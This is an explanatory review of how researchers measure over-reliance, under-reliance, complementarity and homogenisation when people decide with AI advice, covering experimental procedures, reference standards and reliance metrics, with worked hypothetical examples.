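# Measuring over-reliance, complementarity and homogenisation in joint human-AI decisions

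## How an AI-assisted decision is studied

In an AI-assisted decision, a computer system supplies an answer, a score or a draft, and a person decides what to do with it. For example, a radiologist reads an X-ray with software that flags possible findings, or a student keeps, edits or deletes a paragraph that a chatbot wrote. Psychologists, computer scientists and medical researchers study how people use the system's output, because people sometimes accept wrong advice (over-reliance) and sometimes reject correct advice (under-reliance). Researchers also worry that if many people rely on similar systems, their work may become more alike (homogenisation).

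Measuring over-reliance, complementarity or homogenisation requires comparing several answers to the same question. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs, with software that marked every finding as present or absent. For some of the radiologists, the experiment recorded a provisional diagnosis, which is the person's answer alone. The software's mark is the AI's answer alone. The radiologist's final diagnosis is the joint output, the decision or text that a person produces after seeing the AI's contribution. Judging any of these requires a reference standard, meaning the answer (or, for some tasks, the spread of answers) that the situation calls for. The researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled the image earlier had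 seen it.

Reference standards differ in how firm they are. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fakes that online workers had written to order. This task has a ground truth, a correct answer that researchers can establish independently of both the person and the AI. The X-ray standard is less firm, since the original labellers often disagreed with one another. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, used a still less firm standard, an answer key for classroom dilemmas. Seven experts reviewed the key, and Yan describes its answers as the most defensible responses to the evidence supplied, not as the only correct ones.

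### Two-step and one-step procedures

In the two-step procedure, the person answers alone, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. Psychologists first used this procedure, which they called the "judge-advisor system", to study advice between people. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a typical trial. Participants read a profile of someone, make a yes-or-no prediction about that person and rate their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then see the AI's prediction with a written explanation. To show that they read the explanation, they have to pick out the features it highlighted. Finally, they make the prediction and rate their confidence again. The advice can also take the form of a conversation. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had participants answer 30 reasoning questions, discuss five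 of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each, and then answer those five again.

In the one-step procedure, the advice appears together with the problem, so the researcher records no answer from before the advice. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2023) also lists designs that show advice only on request and designs that delay it. Most research on whether people follow the right advice uses the two-step procedure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 such studies, of which 20 used two or more steps and four used one, with some using both.

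When a person's final answer agrees with the AI's, they may have taken the advice or may have held that view all along. Schemmer and colleagues point out that without a first answer, given before the person sees the advice, nobody can trace how they would have decided unaided. For example, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials in Catalonia disagree only 3.2% of the time with RisCanvi, a tool that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, and cites this as a sign of excessive compliance. It may well be, but the officials see the rating first, so researchers cannot tell from the agreement rate alone whether they deferred to the tool or agreed with it independently.

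*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) notes that first answers also allow researchers to calculate how well the best possible combination of the person's and the AI's information would have done, and to compare the joint output with that benchmark, the person alone and the AI alone. A one-step experiment lacks first answers, but adding a separate group who work without AI can partly make up for this. The group provides an average for unaided people, but does not show what a particular participant would have answered in a particular case.

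### A hundred cases

In a hypothetical study, a person and an AI each judge the same 100 yes-or-no cases, and the researcher knows the right answers. The person then sees the AI's answers and decides again.

| First answers | Cases | What the person does after seeing the advice | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and AI both right | 50 | Keeps the shared answer | 50 |
| Only the AI right | 25 | Adopts the AI's answer in 15, keeps own answer in 10 | 15 |
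| Only the person right | 15 | Adopts the AI's answer in 6, keeps own answer in 9 | 9 |
| Person and AI both wrong | 10 | Keeps the shared answer | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 74 |

The person alone scores 65 (50 plus 15), and the AI alone scores 75 (50 plus 25). Together they score 74. A joint score above 75 would have shown complementarity, which means that the pair does better together than either does alone. All the disagreements are in the two middle rows, and two widely used measures, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, use only those rows.

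A one-step experiment would merge cases that the table separates. If the person gave the same final answers, the researcher would see 65 that agreed with right advice and 16 that agreed with wrong advice, but could not tell that in 10 of those 16 cases the person would have made the same mistake without AI.

The example assumes that people never drop an answer the AI has just confirmed, but they occasionally do. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, five of the 70 diagnoses that the two-step radiologists revised had matched the software's mark. The example also leaves out the kind of AI used, which affects the size of the bottom row. Seven of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a simulated system whose answers the researchers had scripted. Steyvers and Kumar warn that scripted advice lacks a feature of real systems, whose answers correlate to some degree with people's.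 An experimenter who scripts the advice therefore also decides, perhaps without meaning to, how often the person and the AI will be wrong together.

### What asking for a first answer does to people

The larger problem with the two-step procedure is that it may change the behaviour it records. Someone who has just committed to an answer may defend it, or may have thought harder about the case than they otherwise would have.

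Fogliato and colleagues tested this by giving 11 radiologists the one-step procedure and eight the two-step. Final diagnoses matched the software in 91% of findings with one step and 89% with two. The gap looks small partly because most findings were absent from most images, and the radiologists and the software tended to agree on those absences. When the software did flag a finding, one-step radiologists reported it 71% of the time and two-step radiologists 65%. The two-step group rarely changed their answers after seeing the advice. They made 70 revisions in 10,560 diagnoses, which amounted to about 5% of the cases in which they had first disagreed with the software. Because there were so few participants, the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

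Yan's experiment was larger and assigned people at random. Trainee teachers at a Chinese university worked through 12 classroom scenarios, with good advice on six and misleading advice on the other six. Under misleading advice, those who answered before seeing the advice got 53.5% of items right, against 37.3% for those who saw it first. Under good advice, the figures were 65.2% and 66.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Answering first may still moderately reduce accuracy when the advice is good, because the estimate is compatible with such a loss and Yan did not design the experiment to establish equivalence.

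Agudo and colleagues asked 150 participants to judge the guilt of defendants with help from a fictitious AI, which was wrong about one defendant in three. On that defendant, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing the AI were right, against 36.8% of those who judged afterwards. The 66.2% is an unaided score, so it does not show that answering first protects people from wrong advice. Once those participants had seen the AI's assessment and could confirm or change their answer, only 43.2% were right, against 34.2% of the group who saw the AI first, and the difference was no longer significant. Participants rated the probability of guilt as "high", "medium" or "low". Of the 74 who judged first, only 10 adopted the AI's verdict outright, while 32 ended on "medium". Wrong advice can evidently lead people away from a correct judgment without making them adopt the AI's, and a yes-or-no task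 cannot record this.

The procedure can also change what counts as following the AI. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked 86 people whether two photographs showed the same person. The advice appeared either at once or only when the participant's first answer contradicted it. Showing it only after a contradiction cut the share of decisions in which people accepted wrong advice from 2.12% to 0.9%. But in a further 1.92% of decisions, the participant's first answer matched the AI's error, so no advice appeared. Counting these, final answers agreed with a wrong AI slightly more often than when advice came at once. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two arrangements.

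So the evidence on accuracy is mixed, as Steyvers and Kumar also found. The evidence on reliance shows more of a pattern. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) describes a trade-off in which making people deliberate first can reduce over-reliance but may increase under-reliance. Agudo and colleagues observe that decision systems in the public sector typically show their assessment at the start. A two-step experiment will probably understate how far people follow a tool of that kind.

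### Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour

Many studies ask people how much they trust the AI, which is easier than observing what they do. But the answer describes an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) compares two experiments that both set out to measure trust. One counted how often people followed the machine's prediction, and reported that explanations raised trust. The other used a survey scale and found that an explanation made no difference. The two findings do not conflict, because the first experiment measured reliance and the second measured attitude.

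In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024) tested the most common trust questionnaire on 1,485 people. The answers fitted better as two separate quantities, trust and distrust, than as the single scale the questionnaire's designers had intended.

How much people say they trust an adviser can be a poor guide to how they act on its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity after chatting with an AI, with another person or with nobody. They rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human adviser, by nearly one standard deviation. Average donations were £25.8 after AI advice, £28.3 after human advice and £30.4 without advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The similar donations are weak evidence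 that trust has no influence, because when advisers of either kind suggested a sum, it was nearly the same, about £36. But they are good evidence that a researcher who had collected only the ratings would have predicted a difference in behaviour that did not appear. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites work with the opposite pattern, in which reliance rose as tasks became more complex and uncertain while trust did not change.

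Schemmer and colleagues accept that trust generally increases reliance, and a trust questionnaire may help explain why someone followed advice. But it cannot measure how often they did so or whether the advice was worth following.

### The single case and the population

For the 100-case table, the researcher compares each joint output with the right answer, one case at a time. This method cannot detect homogenisation. Suppose thirty job applicants ask the same chatbot for a cover letter, and each receives a good one with no mistakes, but the letters are all very similar. To detect this, a researcher has to compare outputs across the population of applicants. The researcher also needs a human baseline, meaning the outputs of unaided people on the same task, to know how much similarity is normal.

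In a single case, a person can err by staying too close to the AI's answer or by departing from it when it was right. Across a population, outputs can be too uniform, as with the letters, or too varied, as when two radiologists reach opposite conclusions about the same dog.

Fogliato and colleagues measured agreement among radiologists with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Diagnoses were more uniform in the one-step group, which saw the software's marks at the outset, with a kappa of 0.55 against 0.49 in the two-step group. The radiologists who had originally labelled the images, working independently, had reached 0.44, a rough human baseline since they were different people. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 91% with one step and 90% with two, because the one-step radiologists followed the software more closely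 both when it was right and when it was wrong.

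## What a context requires: one right answer, a range of answers, or variety

Fogliato and colleagues found that radiologists agreed with one another more when they saw the software's marks from the start. Whether more agreement is good depends on the context. If the marks are right, it means fewer missed findings, but more agreement among short stories would leave readers with less to choose from. A researcher therefore has to choose a reference standard that suits the context before calling outputs "too similar" or "too different".

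To distinguish three kinds of context, suppose that a hundred people use the same AI system on the same task and all hand in the same good answer.

In a single-answer context, such as judging whether an X-ray shows a broken bone, there is a ground truth, and a hundred identical right answers are a complete success. Agreement with the AI is still not the goal. Raees and Papangelis point out that counting how often people agree with the AI or switch to its answer does not show whether they relied on it appropriately, because that depends on whether the advice was correct.

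In a range context, several answers are acceptable and reasonable people differ, often because they weigh values differently. One example is how much of a lottery prize to give to charity. If all hundred people choose the same sum, none has made a mistake. But if they would have chosen very different sums without AI, the system has probably changed many of their answers, and it matters whether it gave them good reasons or just a number to copy. Answers outside the range are still unacceptable.

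In a variety context, differences between people's outputs are part of the aim. Readers want different stories, and a research field makes little progress if everyone proposes the same experiment. A hundred identical stories would fail to meet this aim even if each one were excellent.

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts requests to language models into eight categories, and two of its examples complicate the scheme above. "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has a ground truth but about twenty right answers, so a checkable question can still allow a range. The number of divisors of 196 has one right answer but several ways to reach it, so a class of students could rightly agree on the answer while using different methods. The same task can therefore belong to different contexts depending on whether the answer or the method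 is being assessed.

The same researchers asked 22 people to label pairs of AI responses as the same or meaningfully different. Within each group of labellers, agreement was 99% for questions with one right answer and 74% for creative writing, the lowest of the seven categories. These figures are rough because each category had only 15 pairs, but they suggest that variety in stories is hard to measure, since people do not fully agree on what makes two stories different.

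### The aim of the task

Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, makes the worth of variety depend on what a task is for. The framework places a model's outputs on a line from homogeneity to heterogeneity, and then considers whether the aim of the task rewards or penalises variation. The title names the four results:

- When the aim is factual correctness, variation is error ("madness"). A chatbot should not give France different capitals on different days.
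- When the aim is to be useful to a user, as in brainstorming, variation is creativity ("magic").
- When the aim is fair representation, uniformity is the failing ("sin"), because a model that always falls back on the majority leaves other people out.
- When the aim is safety, uniformity is a virtue ("heaven"). A model should refuse a dangerous request however the user words it.

Dhingra writes about model outputs, but the reasoning also applies to what people produce with models. It adds a reason for uniformity unrelated to truth. A company wants its chatbot to give every customer the same answer about refunds, and would want the same from its human staff, even if several refund policies would have been reasonable.

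The most serious objection is that many tasks have several aims at once and the framework does not rank them. In Dhingra's example, a person asks how to manage severe chronic pain. Accuracy and safety call for uniform answers, while usefulness calls for a wide choice of treatments. Dhingra proposes converging on safe, accurate content while varying the options. This works because the demands apply to different parts of the answer, which is not always the case. Dhingra also cites research on medical uses in which leaving out a patient's age and race can avoid stereotypes but can make diagnosis less accurate, and an answer cannot both use that information and omit it. Dhingra accepts that the framework reveals such conflicts without resolving them, so it can help a researcher list the standards that might apply, but someone still has to choose between them.

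Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that the people with a stake in the outputs should make that choice by stating which differences matter to them and how to measure them. In an experiment with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, love stories about a nurse tended by default to feature a woman in a heterosexual relationship. Someone who cared only about plot or vocabulary might have found plenty of variety in these stories, while someone who cared about which people appear in them would have found little.

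### What a community accepts

In a range context, people still treat some answers as out of bounds. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) trace these bounds to conventions and sanctions. Conventions are patterns of behaviour that people repeat because of precedent, and sanctions are words or actions that convey social approval or disapproval. They call a behaviour a norm when a widely shared convention of sanctioning encourages it or discourages its opposite. Some norms are explicit, such as laws. Others are implicit, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. People notice when implicit norms are violated, but nobody can state them precisely.

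On this view, the reference standard for a value judgement is what the relevant community would approve of, which varies between communities. A curse word may suit a comedy script but not a kindergarten lesson. Leibo and colleagues think a single standard for all contexts would be counterproductive, since a system that tries to please every audience may please none. They also deny that all moral disagreements are misunderstandings that more thought would clear up. People hold conflicting values, and societies survive because laws, courts and informal norms keep the conflicts under control. If they are right, a researcher who finds unaided people divided over a value judgement should not treat the division as noise and average it away.

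Communities sometimes approve of bad things, and Leibo and colleagues note that past societies considered slavery appropriate. They also cite research showing that women volunteer for unrewarding tasks more often than men, are asked to do them more often, and accept more often. An AI system that helped managers assign office chores in line with these expectations would match the norm perfectly and repeat the unfairness. Leibo and colleagues concede that what is "appropriate" is not always "morally good". As a reference standard, their theory can therefore help to predict which answers a community will accept, but it cannot settle the moral question of whether the community ought to accept them.

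The theory also gives a reason to worry about uniformity in contexts that allow a range of answers. Leibo and colleagues describe how norms improve when small groups try out new ones in parallel and others copy the successful ones. If most groups took advice from one system that reproduced current norms, they would probably try out fewer new ones.

### Four hard cases

The table applies the three kinds of context to tasks that do not fit neatly into any one of them. A researcher could observe each sign.

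| Case | Context | Sign of too much convergence | Sign of too much divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | Single answer, with borderline cases | Doctors who saw a wrong AI diagnosis make that same error more often than unaided doctors do | Doctors reach opposite conclusions, or reject AI findings, in cases that a biopsy could settle and later does |
| Hiring shortlist | Range, within the requirements of the job | Among equally qualified applicants, recruiters' choices shift towards the group that the AI favours | The same application passes or fails depending on which recruiter reads it |
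| College application essay | Variety in content, single answer for facts | Different applicants' essays share more anecdotes and arguments than unaided essays on the same question | Essays do not answer the question, or describe events that never happened to the applicant |
| Ruling on whether a remark is sexist | Range, with a demand for equal treatment | Rulings and reasons cluster around the AI's usual ones, even for remarks that divide unaided people | Two employees make the same remark in the same circumstances and receive different rulings |

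Experts disagree a great deal about diagnoses, even though a patient either has a disease or does not. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance overall and only 48% on borderline atypia, where cells look abnormal but not clearly cancerous. In dermatology, laboratory examination of tissue counts as the gold standard, yet *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) cites a study of 60 melanoma cases in three Spanish hospitals in which observers' agreement was only about 0.5 on a kappa scale like the one Fogliato and colleagues used.

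When experts disagree on a question, it may have several acceptable answers, but a researcher should first check whether the experts lacked a fact that would have settled the matter. Borgohain and Mariathas studied disagreement in HealthBench, a data set in which doctors judged whether AI answers to health questions met set criteria. The doctors split on 22.5% of cases. The odds of a split were about two and a half times as high where the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded as where nothing was uncertain. Where the medicine itself was uncertain, the odds were no higher. Missing information still explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the variation remains unexplained.

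Many different hiring shortlists can be defensible, and the danger is a systematic tilt. *BiasLab* (2026), a framework for measuring bias in language models, cites an experiment in which people who received recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Without AI, people chose candidates from the different groups at equal rates. Equal rates are a good standard only if the groups were equally qualified, but either way the shift shows that the AI changed people's choices. A researcher who studies only one employer will also miss the harm to applicants whom every employer rejects because they all use the same system.

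The essay is mostly a variety context, although two applicants who mention the date of the same historical event should agree on it. Dhingra cites research on AI-written stories that differed in wording but repeated the same plot elements. If essays do the same, a check for shared phrases would miss the convergence. Hundreds of teenagers writing about a challenge they overcame will also produce many similar essays without any help. The human-relative diversity ratio is one measure that allows for this human baseline.

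### When people disagree about sexism

A ground truth is hardest to justify in the last case, which Aoyagui, Stemmler and colleagues (2025) studied in *A Matter of Perspective(s)*. They collected 101 scenarios of possible subtle sexism from online discussions, such as a man insisting on helping a woman or a comment about women and shopping. They showed each of 104 people in the United States five or six scenarios and asked whether each scenario was sexist and why. They also put every scenario three times to each of four language models (GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, and Llama 3.1 from Meta). They compared all five sets of answers on equal terms, without treating the human answers as correct.

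| | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist | 53% | 36% | 52% | 56% | 63% |
| Not sexist | 38% | 49% | 9% | 12% | 9% |
| It depends | 6% | 11% | 32% | 22% | 26% |
| No verdict | 3% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 2% |
| Answers that consider harm to the victim | 15% | 26% | 84% | 82% | 95% |

People and the three newer models called scenarios sexist at fairly similar rates. People mostly judged the rest not sexist, while the newer models often gave conditional answers. The researchers also recorded whether each answer considered harm to the victim, the intentions of the person accused, or the answerer's own beliefs and experience. Human answers used an average of 0.57 of these perspectives, the fewest of any set, compared with 1.40 for Llama 3.1.

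The gap in perspectives may partly reflect differences in effort and answer length. Participants typed their answers into an online survey, and the researchers discarded 209 of the 516 as nonsensical or incomplete. That left about three usable human answers per scenario, too few to show how opinion on a particular remark divides. The models are also several generations old. Nobody in the study saw a model's answer before giving their own, so the study contains no joint outputs. If assisted people began to answer "it depends" a quarter of the time and to mention the victim in nearly every case, a researcher would have good reason to suspect that they were adopting the models' habits.

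### What can stand in for a ground truth

Most medical conditions have no single error-free test, so panels of doctors often decide the final diagnosis (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013, *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*). Panels usually settle disagreements by taking the majority's answer, which makes a two-to-one split look as certain as a unanimous verdict.

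Leaving out cases on which experts disagree can change which of two judges appears better. Rikhye et al. (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, sorted skin cases by how far a panel of three dermatologists agreed. In one of their two data sets, the panel was unanimous on 29.5% of cases and completely split on 40.7%. The researchers counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the first three suggestions. On unanimous cases, dermatologists scored 91.5% and the AI 81.6%. On completely split cases, they scored 61.6% and 63.0%, too close to show which was better. A study that dropped the contested cases would report a clear human lead that did not exist in the completely split cases, the largest group.

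The panel may also have seen AI suggestions while it worked, in which case the AI's errors can enter the standard. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (Olayinka, 2026) compared labels that five readers gave to 1,144 points in breast-cancer images, first without AI suggestions and later with them. It then checked both sets of labels against the output of a different AI system. The readers agreed with that system 54.7% of the time in both conditions, but 19.6% of the individual labels had switched between agreement and disagreement, and the switches cancelled out. Some of these switches may have occurred because people are inconsistent when they label the same thing twice, and the order of the two rounds was fixed, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the suggestions. It does show that many labels in the standard can change while the agreement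 rate stays the same.

Later outcomes can sometimes establish the right answer. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* used laboratory results to confirm cancers among 220 women, and counted the others as healthy if a two-year follow-up was normal. This standard is much more reliable than opinion, but it would count a woman as healthy if her cancer stayed hidden for more than two years.

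Outcomes are more misleading when the records cover only some people. *Symptom checkers*, a review of apps that suggest diagnoses, examined nine studies that used real patients and covered a broad range of conditions. Seven recruited people at healthcare facilities and took the diagnoses from their records. Those records leave out patients who stayed at home, who may include people an app would have wrongly reassured. The review recommends that a panel of clinicians judge each case after a set period, using follow-up by phone or other means.

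Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, give a general account of the problem. They distinguish the outcome that decision-makers care about, Y\*, from the recorded stand-in, Y. For example, an employer cares about job performance, but the data contain supervisors' reviews, which may reflect prejudice. The decision also affects which outcomes anyone can observe, because an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. It can also affect Y and Y\* differently. If a hospital enrols a patient in a treatment programme, the patient's health may improve while the cost of care rises, so a researcher who uses cost as a stand-in for medical need would mistake a good decision for a bad one.

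**Procedural norms.** People who disagree about the right answer can often agree on a fair way to reach one. To decide whether a remark was sexist, an organisation might require the decision-maker to hear both employees, apply a written policy and give reasons. A researcher can check whether that happened without knowing the right answer. But a decision-maker can follow the procedure carefully and still apply an unjust policy, and AI makes some of the evidence of care easy to fake. In Aoyagui and colleagues' study, 35% of Llama 3.1's answers combined the viewpoints of the victim and the accused without adding the answerer's own, compared with 1% of the human answers. A manager who pasted in such an answer would seem to have weighed both sides without doing so.

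In range and variety contexts, the most direct substitute for a single right answer is the distribution of answers people give without AI. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* cites a similar proposal for medicine, that when the reference standard is subjective, researchers should measure agreement with human comparators and not claim accuracy against an unquestioned truth.

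Critics can object that unaided people are a poor standard to follow. Rios-Sialer argues that human writing already underrepresents and misrepresents minorities, and unaided recruiters may be prejudiced too. People can also miss perspectives that an AI raises. In 75% of Aoyagui and colleagues' scenarios, Llama 3.1 raised at least one that no human answer had included. If the target were the spread of unaided human answers, an AI that broadened people's thinking would count as a source of error.

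Unaided answers serve as a baseline for measuring what the AI changed, and they need not be the target. Judging whether the change was an improvement requires a second standard, such as equal treatment of equally qualified applicants. If recruiters were prejudiced and a tool led them all to treat applicants equally, comparison with the baseline would show strong convergence, and the second standard would show that the convergence was welcome. This answers the charge of bias, but we can't tell from the baseline alone how much variety is enough.

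Individual answers can be narrow even when the set of answers is varied, so the claim that people are too uniform also needs care. Aoyagui and colleagues measured how far answers to the same scenario shared perspectives, on a scale from 0 (none in common) to 1 (identical). Human answers averaged 0.29 and Llama 3.1's averaged 0.66. If three people consulted that model about the same remark, each would probably receive a fuller argument than they would have written, but the three arguments would be more alike.

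## Over-reliance and under-reliance counted case by case

When a task has a ground truth, a researcher can mark each piece of advice and each final answer as right or wrong, then count how often people followed the AI when it was wrong. Most experiments on over-reliance do some version of this, but they differ in which cases they count, and that choice can greatly change the result.

The table shows seven common measures for the hypothetical person who judged 100 cases, saw the AI's answers and judged again. The AI was right in 75 cases. The person's initial answers differed from the AI's in 40 cases, and 74 of their final answers were right.

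| Measure | What the researcher counts | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the AI's, out of all cases | 81 of 100 | 81% |
| Switch fraction | Changes to the AI's answer, out of all first disagreements | 21 of 40 | 52.5% |
| Over-reliance, simplest form | Final answers that accept wrong advice, out of all wrong advice | 16 of 25 | 64% |
| Under-reliance, simplest form | Final answers that reject right advice, out of all right advice | 10 of 75 | 13% |
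| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Changes to the AI's answer, out of cases where only the AI was right at first | 15 of 25 | 60% |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | First answers kept, out of cases where only the person was right at first | 9 of 15 | 60% |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | Right final answers, out of all first disagreements | 24 of 40 | 60% |

The AI gave wrong advice in 25 cases, and in 25 other cases it was right when the person was at first wrong. The two counts are equal by coincidence.

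The agreement fraction is a poor measure of an AI's influence, because people often agree with the AI before they see its answer. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) analysed two-step experiments with doctors. Twelve radiologists examined 120 knee scans, and their final answers matched the AI's 71% of the time. Seven orthopaedists examined 12 X-rays of the spine, and theirs matched 72% of the time. But the radiologists changed an answer to match the AI in only 3% of their decisions, compared with 19% for the orthopaedists. The 19% is a rough estimate because it is based on only 84 decisions, but the two groups clearly used the AI very differently despite agreeing with it about equally often.

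The switch fraction measures influence, but not whether the influence was good. Of the 21 switches in the 100-case example, 15 corrected a mistake and six introduced one. If the counts had been reversed, the switch fraction would still be 52.5%, but the person would have finished with 56 right answers instead of 74.

Studies that report "over-reliance" may be measuring different quantities. The simplest form gives 64% in the example. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only cases in which a person abandons a right answer for the AI's wrong one. In the example, this happened in 6 of the 15 cases where it could have, or 40%. The formula in Raees and Papangelis' appendix divides the same six cases by all 40 disagreements, which gives 15%. Kokje and colleagues' face-matching study reported acceptance of wrong advice as a share of all decisions, which here would be 16%. None of these figures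 is wrong, but a reader who compares rates across papers without checking the denominators could easily see a difference that is not there.

### When the advice is a number

People often ask for an estimate instead of a yes or no, and then they can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers measure how far they move with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

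Suppose someone estimates the monthly rent of a flat at £1,000, an AI suggests £1,400, and the person settles on £1,100. They have moved £100 out of a possible £400, so the weight of advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 means that they ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it completely. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down, which would give 4 here.)

Schemmer and colleagues object that the weight measures how much advice people take, not whether they were right to take it. In the example, the weight is 0.25 whether the true rent is £1,400, in which case the person should have moved further, or £1,000, in which case they should not have moved at all. Because the vertical bars discard minus signs, someone who moved away from the advice, down to £900, would also score 0.25. When the advice is very close to the first estimate, a small change can produce a very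 large weight, and when the two are equal the weight is undefined.

For yes-or-no questions, the measure equals the switch fraction, because it averages weights of 1 for each disagreement where the person switches and 0 for each where they do not.

### Three views of the same event

Raees and Papangelis sort the ways of judging reliance into three views. Under the traditional view, a researcher looks only at the AI's advice, the person's final answer and the correct answer. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, rejecting right advice is under-reliance, and everything else is appropriate. Under the appropriateness view, from Schemmer and colleagues, the researcher also looks at the person's first answer and counts only cases in which it differed from the AI's. The dominance view, proposed by Cabitza and colleagues in 2023, concerns how strongly the AI sways people and whether it sways them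 for better or worse.

In a yes-or-no task, the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight possible sequences. The table gives each sequence's label under the three views and its count in the 100-case example. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) contains an earlier version of the comparison.

| First answer | AI | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | Cases |
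|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 15 |
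| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 9 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance | 50 |

A doctor misses a fracture, sees that the software has flagged it, and changes the diagnosis. This counts as "appropriate reliance" under the traditional view, "correct AI reliance" under the appropriateness view, and "beneficial over-reliance" under the dominance view. Under the dominance view, over-reliance seems to mean giving up one's own answer for the AI's, whether or not this was a mistake.

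The views differ in substance when the person and the AI make the same mistake. The traditional view counts all ten such cases in the example as over-reliance, and they account for most of the 64% figure. The appropriateness view leaves them out.

The traditional view also adds little to ordinary accuracy. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) point out in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* that in a yes-or-no task, the share of cases in which people accept right advice or reject wrong advice equals their final accuracy. In the table, the cases labelled "appropriate reliance" add up to 74, which is the person's score.

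The eight rows are not enough when a task has more than two options. A person might mistake a warbler for a finch and stick with finch after the AI labels it a sparrow. The person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer are all wrong, so the first row would class this as over-reliance, even though the person rejected the advice. Ten of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used tasks with several options, and researchers who use such tasks have to record whether the person's wrong answer was the same as the AI's.

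### What researchers have counted

Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments, published since 2018, that measured appropriate reliance through people's behaviour and not only through questionnaires. Of 729 search results, 22 met their criteria. Ten took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. Most of the studies used several measures:

| Measure | Studies, out of 22 |
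|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement fraction | 8 |
| Switch fraction | 8 |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 5 |
| Weight of advice | 1 |

Five studies reported over-reliance but not under-reliance. If a researcher counts only the wrong advice that people accept, any change that makes people more suspicious of the AI will look like an improvement, even if they also start to reject good advice. One of the five did report RAIR, which would reveal this loss.

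Twenty of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, and about 45% of the studies set tasks unrelated to their participants' expertise. An experienced radiologist knows more that could help catch a mistake, and has more to lose by missing one, than someone paid a few pence to judge a hotel review. The measures would work equally well with professionals, but professionals' scores may differ from the typical values in this literature.

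### Why count only disagreements?

The argument for RAIR and RSR is that a person may agree with the AI by coincidence. In their 2022 paper, Schemmer and colleagues imagine 20 cases in which the AI is right ten times and wrong ten times. The person's first answer is right in ten cases, including eight where the AI is also right. If this person ignores the AI completely, their final answers will match right advice in eight cases out of ten and, in a yes-or-no task, wrong advice in eight out of ten. The simplest measure therefore gives an over-reliance rate of 80% for someone who never used the AI.

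RAIR and RSR avoid this. The AI contradicted the person twice when they were wrong and twice when they were right, and they never switched. Their RAIR is therefore 0% and their RSR is 100%, as expected for someone who relies entirely on themselves.

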